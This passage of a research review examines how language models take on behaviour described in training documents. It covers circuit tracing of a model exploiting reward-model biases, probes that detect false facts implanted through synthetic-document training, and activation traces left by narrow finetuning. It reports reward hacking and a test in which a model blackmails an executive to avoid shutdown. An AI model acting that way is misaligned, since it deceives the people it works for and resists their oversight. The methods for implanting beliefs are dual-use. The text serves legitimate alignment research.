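Five more features seemed related to reward-model biases, although the texts that activated them most were harder to interpret. The researchers chose them because those texts sometimes mentioned the biases, the features directly promoted words about particular biases (voting, safe drinking water, calling 911, the populations of countries), and the main feature gave them strong input.

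| Feature | Active with chat labels | Active without them |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward-model-bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

The five related features are not independent confirmation, because anything that gets strong input from a feature active in every chat will tend to be active in chats too. The main feature provides most of the evidence because its label comes from the documents.

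These counts include a comparison with bare text, which the SAE readings on the Assistant token lacked. If training on the documents had shifted every activation toward their topic by a fixed amount, the features should have been active on the bare text too. They were not, which is strong evidence against the constant-shift account, at least as an explanation of these features. It doesn't quite rule the account out, because a transcoder feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. A weak shift could be present everywhere but activate the features only where the chat format adds to it.

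It is less clear which part of the format matters. The bare prompts lacked both labels, so the trigger could be the assistant or any dialogue. Testing a conversation between two named people and a news story that quotes a chatbot would help separate these possibilities. Lindsey and colleagues report neither test, but their graphs suggest the trigger is the assistant, since the bias features get their main input from features for chats with an assistant and for AI.

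### Two biases that the later training left out

In the first example, the user asks for a one-line poem. Haiku writes a line that starts with red roses and blue violets, then continues, "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". It adds a rhyme like this about 85% of the time, although this is one of the five held-out biases. The graph shows what led Haiku to write "And", the word where the reply turns from the poem to the extra rhyme.

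The path begins with the features for the chat format and AI, which activate the bias features. The bias features combine with features for poetry to activate several groups of features for adding a remark to a text that seems finished. Two of these groups raise the probability of "And now".

The combination matters because the main bias feature is on in every chat, and most chats do not end in a rhyme. A much simplified version of an addendum feature would have the strength

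$$g = \max(0,\; w_b\, b + w_p\, p - \theta),$$

where $b$ is the strength of the bias features, $p$ that of the poetry features and $\theta$ a threshold. If neither term can pass the threshold alone, the rhyme needs both an assistant and a poem. The concept can then be active while Haiku discusses the weather without affecting what it writes.

When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48% to about 12%. (The 48% applies after this one-line poem, and the 85% presumably to replies generated from the start.) The features for poetry stayed at full strength, while those for a concluding note fell to zero. The probability of "Human" rose from 23% to 73%, making it the most likely next word. That word marks the start of the user's turn, so Haiku would end its reply there. The intervention therefore produced a normal reply without the bias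 rather than garbled text.

The second example is a question about top law schools. Haiku lists five, praises their faculty and job placement, and after a blank line changes the subject. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from that point. In 42% of them, Haiku urged the user to call 911 if they witness a crime, which is a held-out bias. In 56%, it urged the user to vote. This is a rewarded bias, but the documents describe it as occurring in political discussions, and the law school question isn't political.

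The graph for the first word after the blank line has the same overall shape. Features for the chat format and AI activate the bias features. The bias features and features for law together activate features that promote phrases such as "remember" and "by the way", as well as features for reporting things to the authorities and for civic engagement. Suppressing the bias features cut the 911 advice to 3 of 50 continuations (6%) and eliminated the voting advice. The probability of "Remember" as the next word fell from 32% to 8.5%.

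This is good evidence for a common cause. The two kinds of advice differ in content, and the later training rewarded only one, but both depend on the same features. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the 911 advice by accident, but if it had created a separate habit for law questions, suppressing the bias features should have removed less of that advice.

The size of these effects is harder to interpret. Both examples used an intervention strength of −10, which pushed the features far below zero instead of just switching them off. Elsewhere in the same study, Lindsey and colleagues needed similarly strong interventions on features for unfamiliar names, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The fall from 48% to 12% therefore shows that the bias features *can* control the rhyme, but not that three-quarters of the rhyme's probability normally comes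 from them. Setting the features to zero would come closer to measuring their normal contribution, and pushing unrelated features equally hard would show how much a push of this size disturbs any reply. The study reports neither test for these prompts.

The graphs also don't explain the strangest result from the SAE steering, in which strengthening a reward-model-bias feature made some biased replies *less* likely. Only two of the traced biases, the rhyme and chocolate, were also in the steering tests, and steering made both more likely, as expected. The compliment in Chinese became less likely, but there is no graph for it.

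### Chocolate by a shorter route

The third example involves a bias that the later training did reward. The user asks Haiku to name, in one word, the best ingredient to put in a soup, and Haiku answers "Chocolate". That answer has a probability of 49%, and the next most likely, "Vegetables", has 11%.

The bias features again raise the probability of the biased answer, both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but this time only weakly. Most of the support for "Chocolate" comes from features, such as those for herbs and aromatics, that are active in recipes without chocolate but still promote the word directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the later training hardwired a tendency to mention chocolate wherever food preparation comes up and also strengthened the route through the concept of reward-model biases.

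This is what we would expect from training on examples. When a model is rewarded for putting chocolate in a recipe, training strengthens all the connections that helped produce that choice, the shortest of which runs from recipes to chocolate. If the model has only read about a bias, such as adding a rhyme about the poem to a poem, the connection that produces it must come from the documents, and the graphs suggest that it runs through the described concept. If so, suppressing the concept should remove a held-out bias, which the model has only read about, more completely than one it was rewarded for.

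The voting advice doesn't fit this contrast, because it was a rewarded bias yet disappeared completely when the researchers suppressed the bias features. Haiku may have learned a shortcut from politics to voting that stayed inactive because the question was about law schools, leaving only the route through the concept. A graph for a political question could test this. So far, the evidence for a direct route comes from one rewarded bias on one prompt.

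The shortcut's origin is also an inference. The documents repeatedly mention chocolate and recipes together, and learning to predict those sentences could have linked the two without any demonstration. The main reason to doubt this is that Haiku exploited the biases no more often after training on the documents, though the tag in front of the documents may have suppressed such effects. Comparing the same graph before and after the later training would show when the shortcut appeared.

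Suppressing the bias features still changed Haiku's answer from "Chocolate" to "Vegetables". This is compatible with a weak contribution, because the answer only has to lose its lead. In log-probability the lead is $\ln(49/11) \approx 1.5$. Suppose that the bias features normally add $c$ to it. If their effect is linear, setting them to $-m$ times their normal strength lowers the lead by

$$(1+m)\,c.$$

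The answer changed to "Vegetables" at a strength of −3. With $m = 3$, a contribution of $c \approx 0.37$, a quarter of the lead, is enough to tie the two answers. The change shows that the described concept still has some influence on a practiced habit, but it doesn't show how much that influence normally matters.

### When the link to the assistant formed

The graphs start from a link between the chat format and the concept of reward-model biases. Lindsey and colleagues think this link most likely formed during the later training, when Haiku learned to get high scores from reward models in its role as the assistant, because tying the concept to that character was the simplest mechanism available. The training data makes this plausible. The 47 rewarded biases range from recipes to programming, but all the rewarded replies shared the chat format, so a single connection from the format to the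 concept would have helped with all 47.

Another result in the study suggests that chat training can create connections like this. When Haiku completes a plain sentence about which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, it makes up an answer, pickleball. When asked the same thing in a chat, it apologizes and says it cannot find a record of him. The graph shows features for the chat format directly activating features for being unable to answer, so declining is the default in chats. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, suppresses that default.

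But the documents could have created the link on their own. Haiku was already a finished chat model when it was trained on them, so it had an assistant character that a description could attach to. Many of the documents also describe AI assistants that behave in the biased way, and Haiku could have imitated them. Højmark and colleagues avoided this possibility by keeping such passages out of their own documents.

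The flat exploitation rates after document training don't settle this, even without the complication of the tag. The bias features might already have been active in every chat at that point, but too weakly connected to particular replies to affect them. Later training would then have strengthened those connections and left the features' activation unchanged.

Counting how many of the 100 chats activate the main feature in a model trained on the documents, but not yet given the later training, could show which stage created the link. If the feature is already active, the documents created the link; if not, the later training did. Lindsey and colleagues report no activation counts or graphs for that checkpoint, and all of their evidence comes from the finished model.

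The public Llama replication has not filled this gap either, even though it includes the necessary checkpoint. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for their feature, which is active on both biased replies and the Oxford study, only in the fully trained model. Hoffend examined the checkpoint trained on documents alone in *When are concealment features learned*, but followed concealment features on replies without their prompts, which can't show what the chat format activates. Someone could run the 100 prompts, with and without labels, through each Llama checkpoint and record how strongly Sheshadri and colleagues' feature activates. This would not repeat the experiment exactly, since the feature responds to technical text in the original Llama, but it would show whether the feature's response to chats appears before or after the preference training.

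*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately follows a similar order. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate a persona, and post-training attaches the assistant to it, a step called *persona binding*. The method starts building this link during pretraining by inserting the persona's reflections into ordinary documents, with a special assistant marker before each reflection. The same marker later appears in chats. Haiku's documents were plain text without the chat format, so any link they created to the assistant had to come from their statements about AI systems.

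### What the graphs leave out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the graphs readable, but it also hides part of the computation. In the law-school example, the graph shows that features for law contribute to the first word after the blank line. It can't show why the attention layers drew on that information rather than something else in the conversation. This gap matters for the constant-shift account. In the version that Wang and colleagues propose for conditional behavior, the added vector works by changing what the attention layers attend to, and a graph with frozen attention patterns would miss that change.

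Kamath and colleagues later found a way to include it. The score that decides how strongly position $q$ attends to position $k$ depends on the activations at both positions. If both are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features,

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{(q)} f_j^{(k)}\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the attention head (one of several units that make up an attention layer). For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the older kind of graph showed only that the letter B in the prompt led to the answer "B". With the new method, the researchers found heads that attend to options carrying a feature for correct answers. Moving that feature to another option changed Haiku's answer. Their case studies do not include the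 prompts about reward-model biases.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that even the graphs they chose to present contain significant contributions from error nodes, which represent computation the features don't capture and have no readable meaning. They also grouped related features by hand, so "the bias features" in each graph depend partly on their judgment. Each graph covers a single word of output, and the method had not worked on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. They published examples where the method succeeded, and they claim only that these mechanisms exist in these cases. Three prompts and one model can't show how Haiku produces its other biases, let alone how a model trained on different documents would behave.

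The method is also poorly suited to explaining why a model recalls a description without acting on it. An attribution graph traces active features, so it doesn't show which features were inactive or why. For the checkpoint that could list the 52 biases but did not exploit them, a graph of an ordinary soup recipe would mostly show the features Haiku uses to write soup recipes. Counting how often the bias features are active would be more informative.

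Newer tools remove some of these limits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE features, and built a tracing method on them. This method doesn't replace the MLPs with a transcoder, so the concern about running one on unfamiliar chats would not apply. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that include attention, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. *ADAG* (2026) automates graph labeling and applies it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, on questions about capitals and mathematics. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an experimental use of attribution graphs in an alignment assessment. None of this work appears to have repeated the tracing of reward-model biases,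 either on the public Llama replication or on a newer model.

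## Probes: whether described claims are stored like other knowledge

The features in Haiku show that it has a concept of the Oxford study, but not whether it represents the study as a real event or as a story that appeared many times in its training data. This difference could affect behavior, because a model that represents a description as fiction might repeat it when asked without the description otherwise affecting what the model does.

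Slocum and colleagues studied this question with false claims about the world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, with their standard mix of synthetic documents and web pages, and covered 24 claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
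| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its pretraining text ends, so nothing in that text contradicts a claim about a later event.

The researchers compared document training with two other methods, prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts arguing for each claim, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that holds an existing fact and changes a weight matrix there so that, for example, "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

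### Using and defending a claim

The cake temperature was one of the egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use it by asking for code for a smart oven, advice on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth, and skipped ambiguous answers.

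Document-trained and prompted models both used most of the claims, even in reasoning several steps removed from the original statement. For example, the inverse-cube law affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Weight editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others.

The variety of the documents affected how much the models used the claim. When the researchers replaced the documents with the same number of rewordings of a single text, the models answered direct questions about as well, but they used the claim much less in tasks and estimates.

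The researchers challenged both prompted and document-trained models. They told each model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models usually defended it, except for some egregious claims. One document-trained model was trained on documents saying that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when in fact they voted against doing so. When told that a text stating this contained false beliefs, it objected to a minor detail and repeated that the amendment had passed, whereas the prompted model corrected the result.

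More reasoning did not weaken the implanted claims much either. A document-trained Qwen3-32B reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when the prompt encouraged it to look for contradictions. Search results giving the true account substantially weakened the claims. But search results giving the false account also persuaded the original model, which had never seen the documents, so the effect may show only that models defer to authoritative text in their context.

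The model trained on the inverse-cube law used this false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The documents had evidently added a new answer without removing the old one, and the kind of request determined which one the model used. A single measurement of what this model "believes" about gravity, whether from its answers or its activations, would therefore be misleading.

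### Learning a claim or learning to pretend

The models might have been pretending to believe the documents. To test this, Slocum and colleagues built scenarios in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm. When they told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it often dropped the claim in these scenarios. Models trained on the documents more often kept to subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, so they were probably not pretending in the same way.

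Even when every document began by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, training implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as it did without the warning. The model learned these claims even though it could recognize the warning when asked about it.

The model did not learn the claim when it was trained on chats whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once the researchers removed that prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a role-playing character and left the model's ordinary, truthful character unchanged, which would fit the assistant-character account. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the claim, so the model could use it to predict the replies and had less need to store anything in its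 weights.

### The standard truth probe

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 statements about things such as airlines and plants, half of which put the thing in the wrong category. From the activation $a$ at the last token, the probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top a + b),$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claims. Each question appeared once with the true answer and once with the false one.

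Slocum and colleagues counted a claim as implanted when the probe labeled the false answer true and the true answer false. They interpret this inversion as evidence of belief, because if the model acted on the claim but still represented it as false, the probe should have labeled both answers correctly. After document training, most readings were inverted for every grade of claim except the most egregious. The documents had therefore changed how the model represented the original fact as well as the new claim.

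However, prompting also inverted the readings, and prompted models gave up the same claims when challenged, so an inverted reading isn't enough to show a lasting belief. The probe was trained on chats in which the assistant had picked the right or wrong option, so it may partly track whether an answer is the one the assistant would give in that context. A persuasive system prompt changes that answer without changing what the model has stored. Slocum and colleagues checked that the probe also worked on plain true and false statements, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. When they added a system prompt telling the model to doubt what it had learned, the readings moved back toward the truth more for prompted claims than for document-trained ones.

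Smaller models show a similar pattern with more noise. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used a simpler probe, whose direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The table shows the probability of truth before and after document training, for the claim and for 20 statements it makes more likely. For example, the claim that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 makes it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons.

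| Claim | Llama-3 3B, claim | Llama-3 3B, related | Llama-3 8B, claim | Llama-3 8B, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rules for baking cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| New dwarf planet found in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

The probe assigned a higher probability to every implanted claim after training, but in the larger model the probability of related statements rose for only one of the three claims. A model can apparently represent a claim as true without updating much of what follows from it. These probabilities should be read with some caution, because the probe gave location-dependent arithmetic a 68% probability in the 3B model before it was trained on any of the documents, which probably does not reflect how the model represented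 arithmetic.

The same post found that document training blurred the distinction between true and false statements in general. In the 8B model, the average gap between the readings for obviously true and obviously false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to false training data, but training on mathematical reasoning also shrank the gap, to 0.75, so a change of subject matter could explain much of the effect.

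### A probe trained to catch implanted claims

A standard probe never trains on implanted claims, so it could miss a difference between them and genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter probe to detect such a difference. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones into a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

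The implanted true claims serve as a control. Without them, the probe could succeed by detecting which subjects had appeared in synthetic documents, whether or not the model represented the claims as false. Including them means the probe has to find a direction that groups implanted truths with ordinary truths and implanted falsehoods with ordinary falsehoods.

This probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed all of the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training data, it detected more of the claims about earlier events, so synthetic documents leave a detectable trace. It still missed some of those claims and all of the claims about later events.

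The three earlier events are stronger evidence than the later ones, because the documents had to override contrary information the model already had. The model had no such information about the later events, so nothing in particular would have led it to represent them as false. But a missed claim means only that this probe found no usable direction. Another probe, trained on more than 60 subjects or able to combine directions in more complex ways, might find a difference.

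Most descriptions in experiments on behavior are more like these plausible claims than like the inverse-cube law. A description of a new chatbot that answers in German, or of a study that finds flaws in reward models, contradicts little that a model already knows. If the result carries over, models probably store such descriptions much as they store other facts, and when a model fails to act on one, disbelief is unlikely to be the reason.

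### What the stricter probe detects

Slocum and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the claims that the probe caught. They built a version of it with the simpler average-difference method and compared its direction $w$ with each feature direction $d_i$ in a sparse autoencoder,

$$s_i = w \cdot d_i,$$

and examined the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction. A positive $s_i$ means that the feature pushes the probe toward "true".

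Some of the features were expected for a truth probe. Features for conspiracy theories and for false geography, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, pushed the probe toward "false". So did a feature for hypothetical scenarios, which is active on questions such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims partly as hypotheticals, which would fit the gravity model's ability to use a law it could also identify as false.

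Other features had less to do with truth. Two that pushed the probe toward "true" were active on things that are normal, traditional or cautious. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the writing style of the synthetic documents, which use words for surprise far more often than web pages do. The probe could therefore identify a false claim because the model associates it with surprise, even if the model fully accepts the claim. They caution that a model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim just because the claim can be distinguished from genuine knowledge.

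The two probes can therefore err in opposite directions. The standard probe can label a claim true when the model is only following its prompt, while the stricter one can label a claim false because of how the documents were written. Their results are most convincing where they agree with each other and with the behavioral tests, as they do for the plausible events. Even for those events, the comparison is imperfect because the stricter probe used a smaller model with 40 claims implanted at once and no web text, while the behavioral tests used the 70B model with one claim at a time.

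### Beliefs set by a prompt

Ordinary prompting produced beliefs that models abandoned under pressure, but a model might learn to treat a prompt more like its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train such a model. They put a false fact inside a "facts" tag in the system prompt, followed it with a document written as if the fact were true, and trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document. The main run used 1,025 facts with nearly 500 documents each, along with ordinary chats meant to keep the model from bringing up irrelevant facts. They tested the model on facts not used in training.

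A response counted as a belief only if it followed the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. The original model's responses often followed a fact in the tag but almost always mentioned the source. On simple questions, they met the standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The model that took its facts from the prompt came close to these models on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It cited the prompt much more often in practical tasks and backed down more easily when challenged. Reinforcement learning that penalized mentions of the tag made it behave more like the separately trained models, but that training could also have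 taught it to hide the source of a fact without making it believe the fact more strongly.

They therefore looked at the activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the lens computes a score for every token,

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

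where $J_\ell$ approximates the effect of that layer on the last one, and "norm" and $W_U$ are the model's own final steps for turning activations into words. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. These are the average counts just after the model had read the fact in the tag:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
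|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to take facts from the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to take facts from the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model had an internal signal that marked false facts as false. Document training removed that signal for the implanted fact but left much of it for others, which is good evidence that the change was fairly specific to the documents' claims. The lens also seems to have detected something that the standard truth probe missed, because it flagged facts that a model without document training had only read in its prompt. But the experiments used different models, and Slocum and colleagues used the most persuasive of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger used a bare sentence.

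The near-zero count for the model that takes facts from the tag is harder to interpret. Training had also weakened the signal for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 falsity words to about 0.3. The model may have learned not to check statements in the system prompt, rather than to believe each one. It kept to a false fact through two rebuttals in only 47% of conversations, and before the reinforcement learning, the lens readings did not predict which facts it would keep. After the reinforcement learning, it was less likely to keep facts with more falsity words. The absence of a falsity signal is therefore weak evidence by itself of how firmly a model holds a claim.

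As a side effect, document training made the models more likely to treat invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger made up names, such as a mineral called orrenite, and asked the models whether these and other things were real or fictional. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. The average probability was 34.3% for the models trained on documents about a single fact, and 11.6% for the model that takes facts from the tag. All of them remained confident that real things were real. Some of an implanted claim's apparent truth may therefore come from a general tendency to treat unfamiliar things as real, as well as from what the model learned about the claim.

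### A claim can be true and make no difference

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that document training does not make a model's beliefs any easier to determine. Researchers still have to rule out role-play, and a belief that appears in one context may not appear in another. A model may also represent the description of a behavior as true in every context and still have no reason to act on it.

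Slocum and colleagues' tasks mostly avoid this problem. Someone who asks for oven software wants the right temperature, so a helpful model will use the temperature it treats as correct. The claim that reward models favor recipes with chocolate gives a helpful model no comparable reason to add chocolate. A truth probe could give the same reading for that claim before and after Haiku's later training, even though only the later training made Haiku exploit the biases. The models that could state a grader's preferences but did not follow them when writing code might also have passed any truth probe.

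A preliminary experiment by Sutradhar and Roger comes close to testing a description of the model itself. They used a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, that they had also trained to take facts from the tag. In the scenario, the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, who learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. With no stated goal, the model used the affair to blackmail the executive in 11 of 60 runs. A system prompt telling it to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns raised this to 23 of 60. When the same goal was written in the tag as a fact about Alex, the model used blackmail in 14 of 60 runs, hardly more than with no goal.

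The model may not represent the statement about Alex as true, or it may represent it as true without acting on it. Sutradhar and Roger measured only behavior for facts of this kind, and they do not claim that the model believed them. A lens reading could help distinguish these possibilities, since a strong falsity signal would suggest that the model represents the statement as false. Without such a signal, the model could still represent "Alex's primary goal is to achieve practical results" as true even if the sentence had no effect on the next email it wrote.

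## Comparing activations before and after training on documents

Researchers can subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's and examine the difference, without choosing a distinction to probe for. This directly tests the constant-shift account, which predicts that the difference points in the same direction on any text. Haiku's bias features were almost never active without chat labels, which was evidence against that account, but averaging the difference over thousands of texts can reveal shifts too weak to activate a feature.

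### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model before and after training on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\right).$$

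The first five tokens of a random web page give a model little information about the page's topic. If the average activation difference at that point relates to cakes, that topic can't have come from the pages.

The researchers turned the differences into words in two ways. One applies the model's final steps to $\bar\delta_j$, as if it were the last layer's activation. The other, Patchscope, usually gave clearer results. It uses a prompt in which each word appears twice, with an arrow in between, followed by a placeholder. The researchers replaced the placeholder's activation with a scaled $\bar\delta_j$, which led the model to produce a word for what the difference represents. They also had the trained model answer 20 unrelated requests while steering it with $\bar\delta_j$ as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent.

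One set of documents gives false baking advice, such as using butter straight from the freezer and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. After Gemma 3 1B was trained on these documents, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52%. The Korean word for "you" came second at 40%, and Korean words for "art" and "science" ranked lower. When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

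To measure how much these results reveal, Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 guess the training topic of 33 model organisms. Twenty were document-trained, from five sets of false claims and four models. The others had learned from harmful advice, number sequences or a word-guessing game. Some agents could also send prompts to the models before and after training:

| Agent | Identified the broad topic | Also identified substantial detail |
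|---|---|---|
| With the differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With the differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without the differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Narrow training shifts the model's activations even on unrelated text, as the constant-shift account predicts. LoRA does not cause this shift, since training all the weights left a slightly stronger trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left no clear trace.

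The results are weaker evidence about whether the shift contains the claim. An agent could get credit for the broad topic by saying that a model had trained on baking advice, without identifying the advice as wrong. The steering results are also inconclusive, because Minder and colleagues steered the *trained* model. The vector may only have made the model talk about cakes, while the trained weights supplied the details. A stricter test would add the vector to the original model and check whether that model starts recommending frozen butter.

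All five sets of documents are also about the outside world: baking, a vote in Kansas, a drug approval, Roman concrete and a comment that makes programmers skip code. None describes the model's own behavior, so applying this evidence to a habit like Pangolin's is an extrapolation.

### Removing the direction

Minder and colleagues next tested whether the trained model uses the shift. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the trained model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's, leaving everything else alone:

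$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

As a control, they did the same with directions taken from the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chats. The model uses these directions, so they are a fairer comparison than random vectors, which might have no effect.

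Removing the shift made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents, clearly more than the controls did. It also improved predictions of ordinary web text in Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but the control directions had a similar effect. Training had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing any part of them with the original model's was disruptive.

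Minder and colleagues conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting, much as Slocum and colleagues had suggested. On this view, a constant bias toward baking helps the model predict the documents, and nothing in training limits that bias to contexts where baking is relevant.

However, this test measured the model's predictions rather than its beliefs. A direction could pass the test just by making words such as "oven" and "batter" more likely, because the documents are full of them. Asking the model about butter after removing the direction would show more directly whether the false advice depends on that direction.

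### Diluting the documents

If the shift comes from the narrowness of the documents, mixing in other text should shrink it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding 4,000 samples reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 samples, no agent identified the topic reliably, and with 80,000, steering barely made the output more like the documents.

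They also measured belief, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of the true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace was gone after 4,000 samples, but the belief had weakened too. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B kept much more of the belief as the trace shrank. If the belief depended on the shift, it should have weakened about as much in those models. Llama's result is consistent with the belief depending on the shift, but dilution might also have made Llama learn less of everything.

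Slocum and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. Their standard recipe includes one web page for every document, the ratio at which the agents here failed, but their models still defended most implanted claims in an argument. Their main model was far larger, so the comparison is rough.

A later study did not find that dilution reliably hides the trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to believe false baking facts, to favor Italian food or to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used several kinds of training, including training on documents, and adjusted each run so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then measured how well interpretability tools could reveal the quirk, including an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer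 questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

How each study matched its models may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, so dilution could weaken the learning along with the trace. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the behavior was equally strong, which may have restored the trace too. In either case, models that behave alike can have very different traces. The clearest example comes from models trained on the replies of models from a different family. They showed the quirks about as often as the original models, but the oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the originals. Because they learned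 from demonstrations, they show that a behavior can exist without a readable trace, but not whether this can happen when a model learns the behavior from documents.

A difference in activations is also easy to find. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe could almost perfectly distinguish between two LoRA adapters trained on data unrelated to honesty, about as well as a probe could distinguish honest from dishonest models. Those models were trained on answers rather than documents, but the result shows that a clear difference in activations may be unrelated to the behavior of interest.

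These findings make it more likely that the shift is mainly a by-product of narrow training than that it carries the described content. There is also a problem in principle with the idea that a constant vector carries this content. The vector could make baking more prominent, but the original model associates baking with soft butter and moderate ovens. For the vector to bring out frozen butter instead, training would normally have had to change those associations elsewhere in the weights.

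But a by-product can still influence behavior. A standing bias toward a topic could make the model more likely to recall a description at the right moment, which would help explain why implanted facts came up more often when Apollo's researchers left out the web text. It could also make the model mention the topic when nobody asked about it. Szablewski and colleagues had to exclude some document-trained submarine models from their main results because their answers to unrelated prompts revealed the quirk. The baking models did not have this problem.

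Outside their intended setting, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of replies on average. This doesn't rule out a constant shift in activations, since a weak shift toward submarines might affect a reply only when the conversation is already about the navy.

### When a single vector is enough

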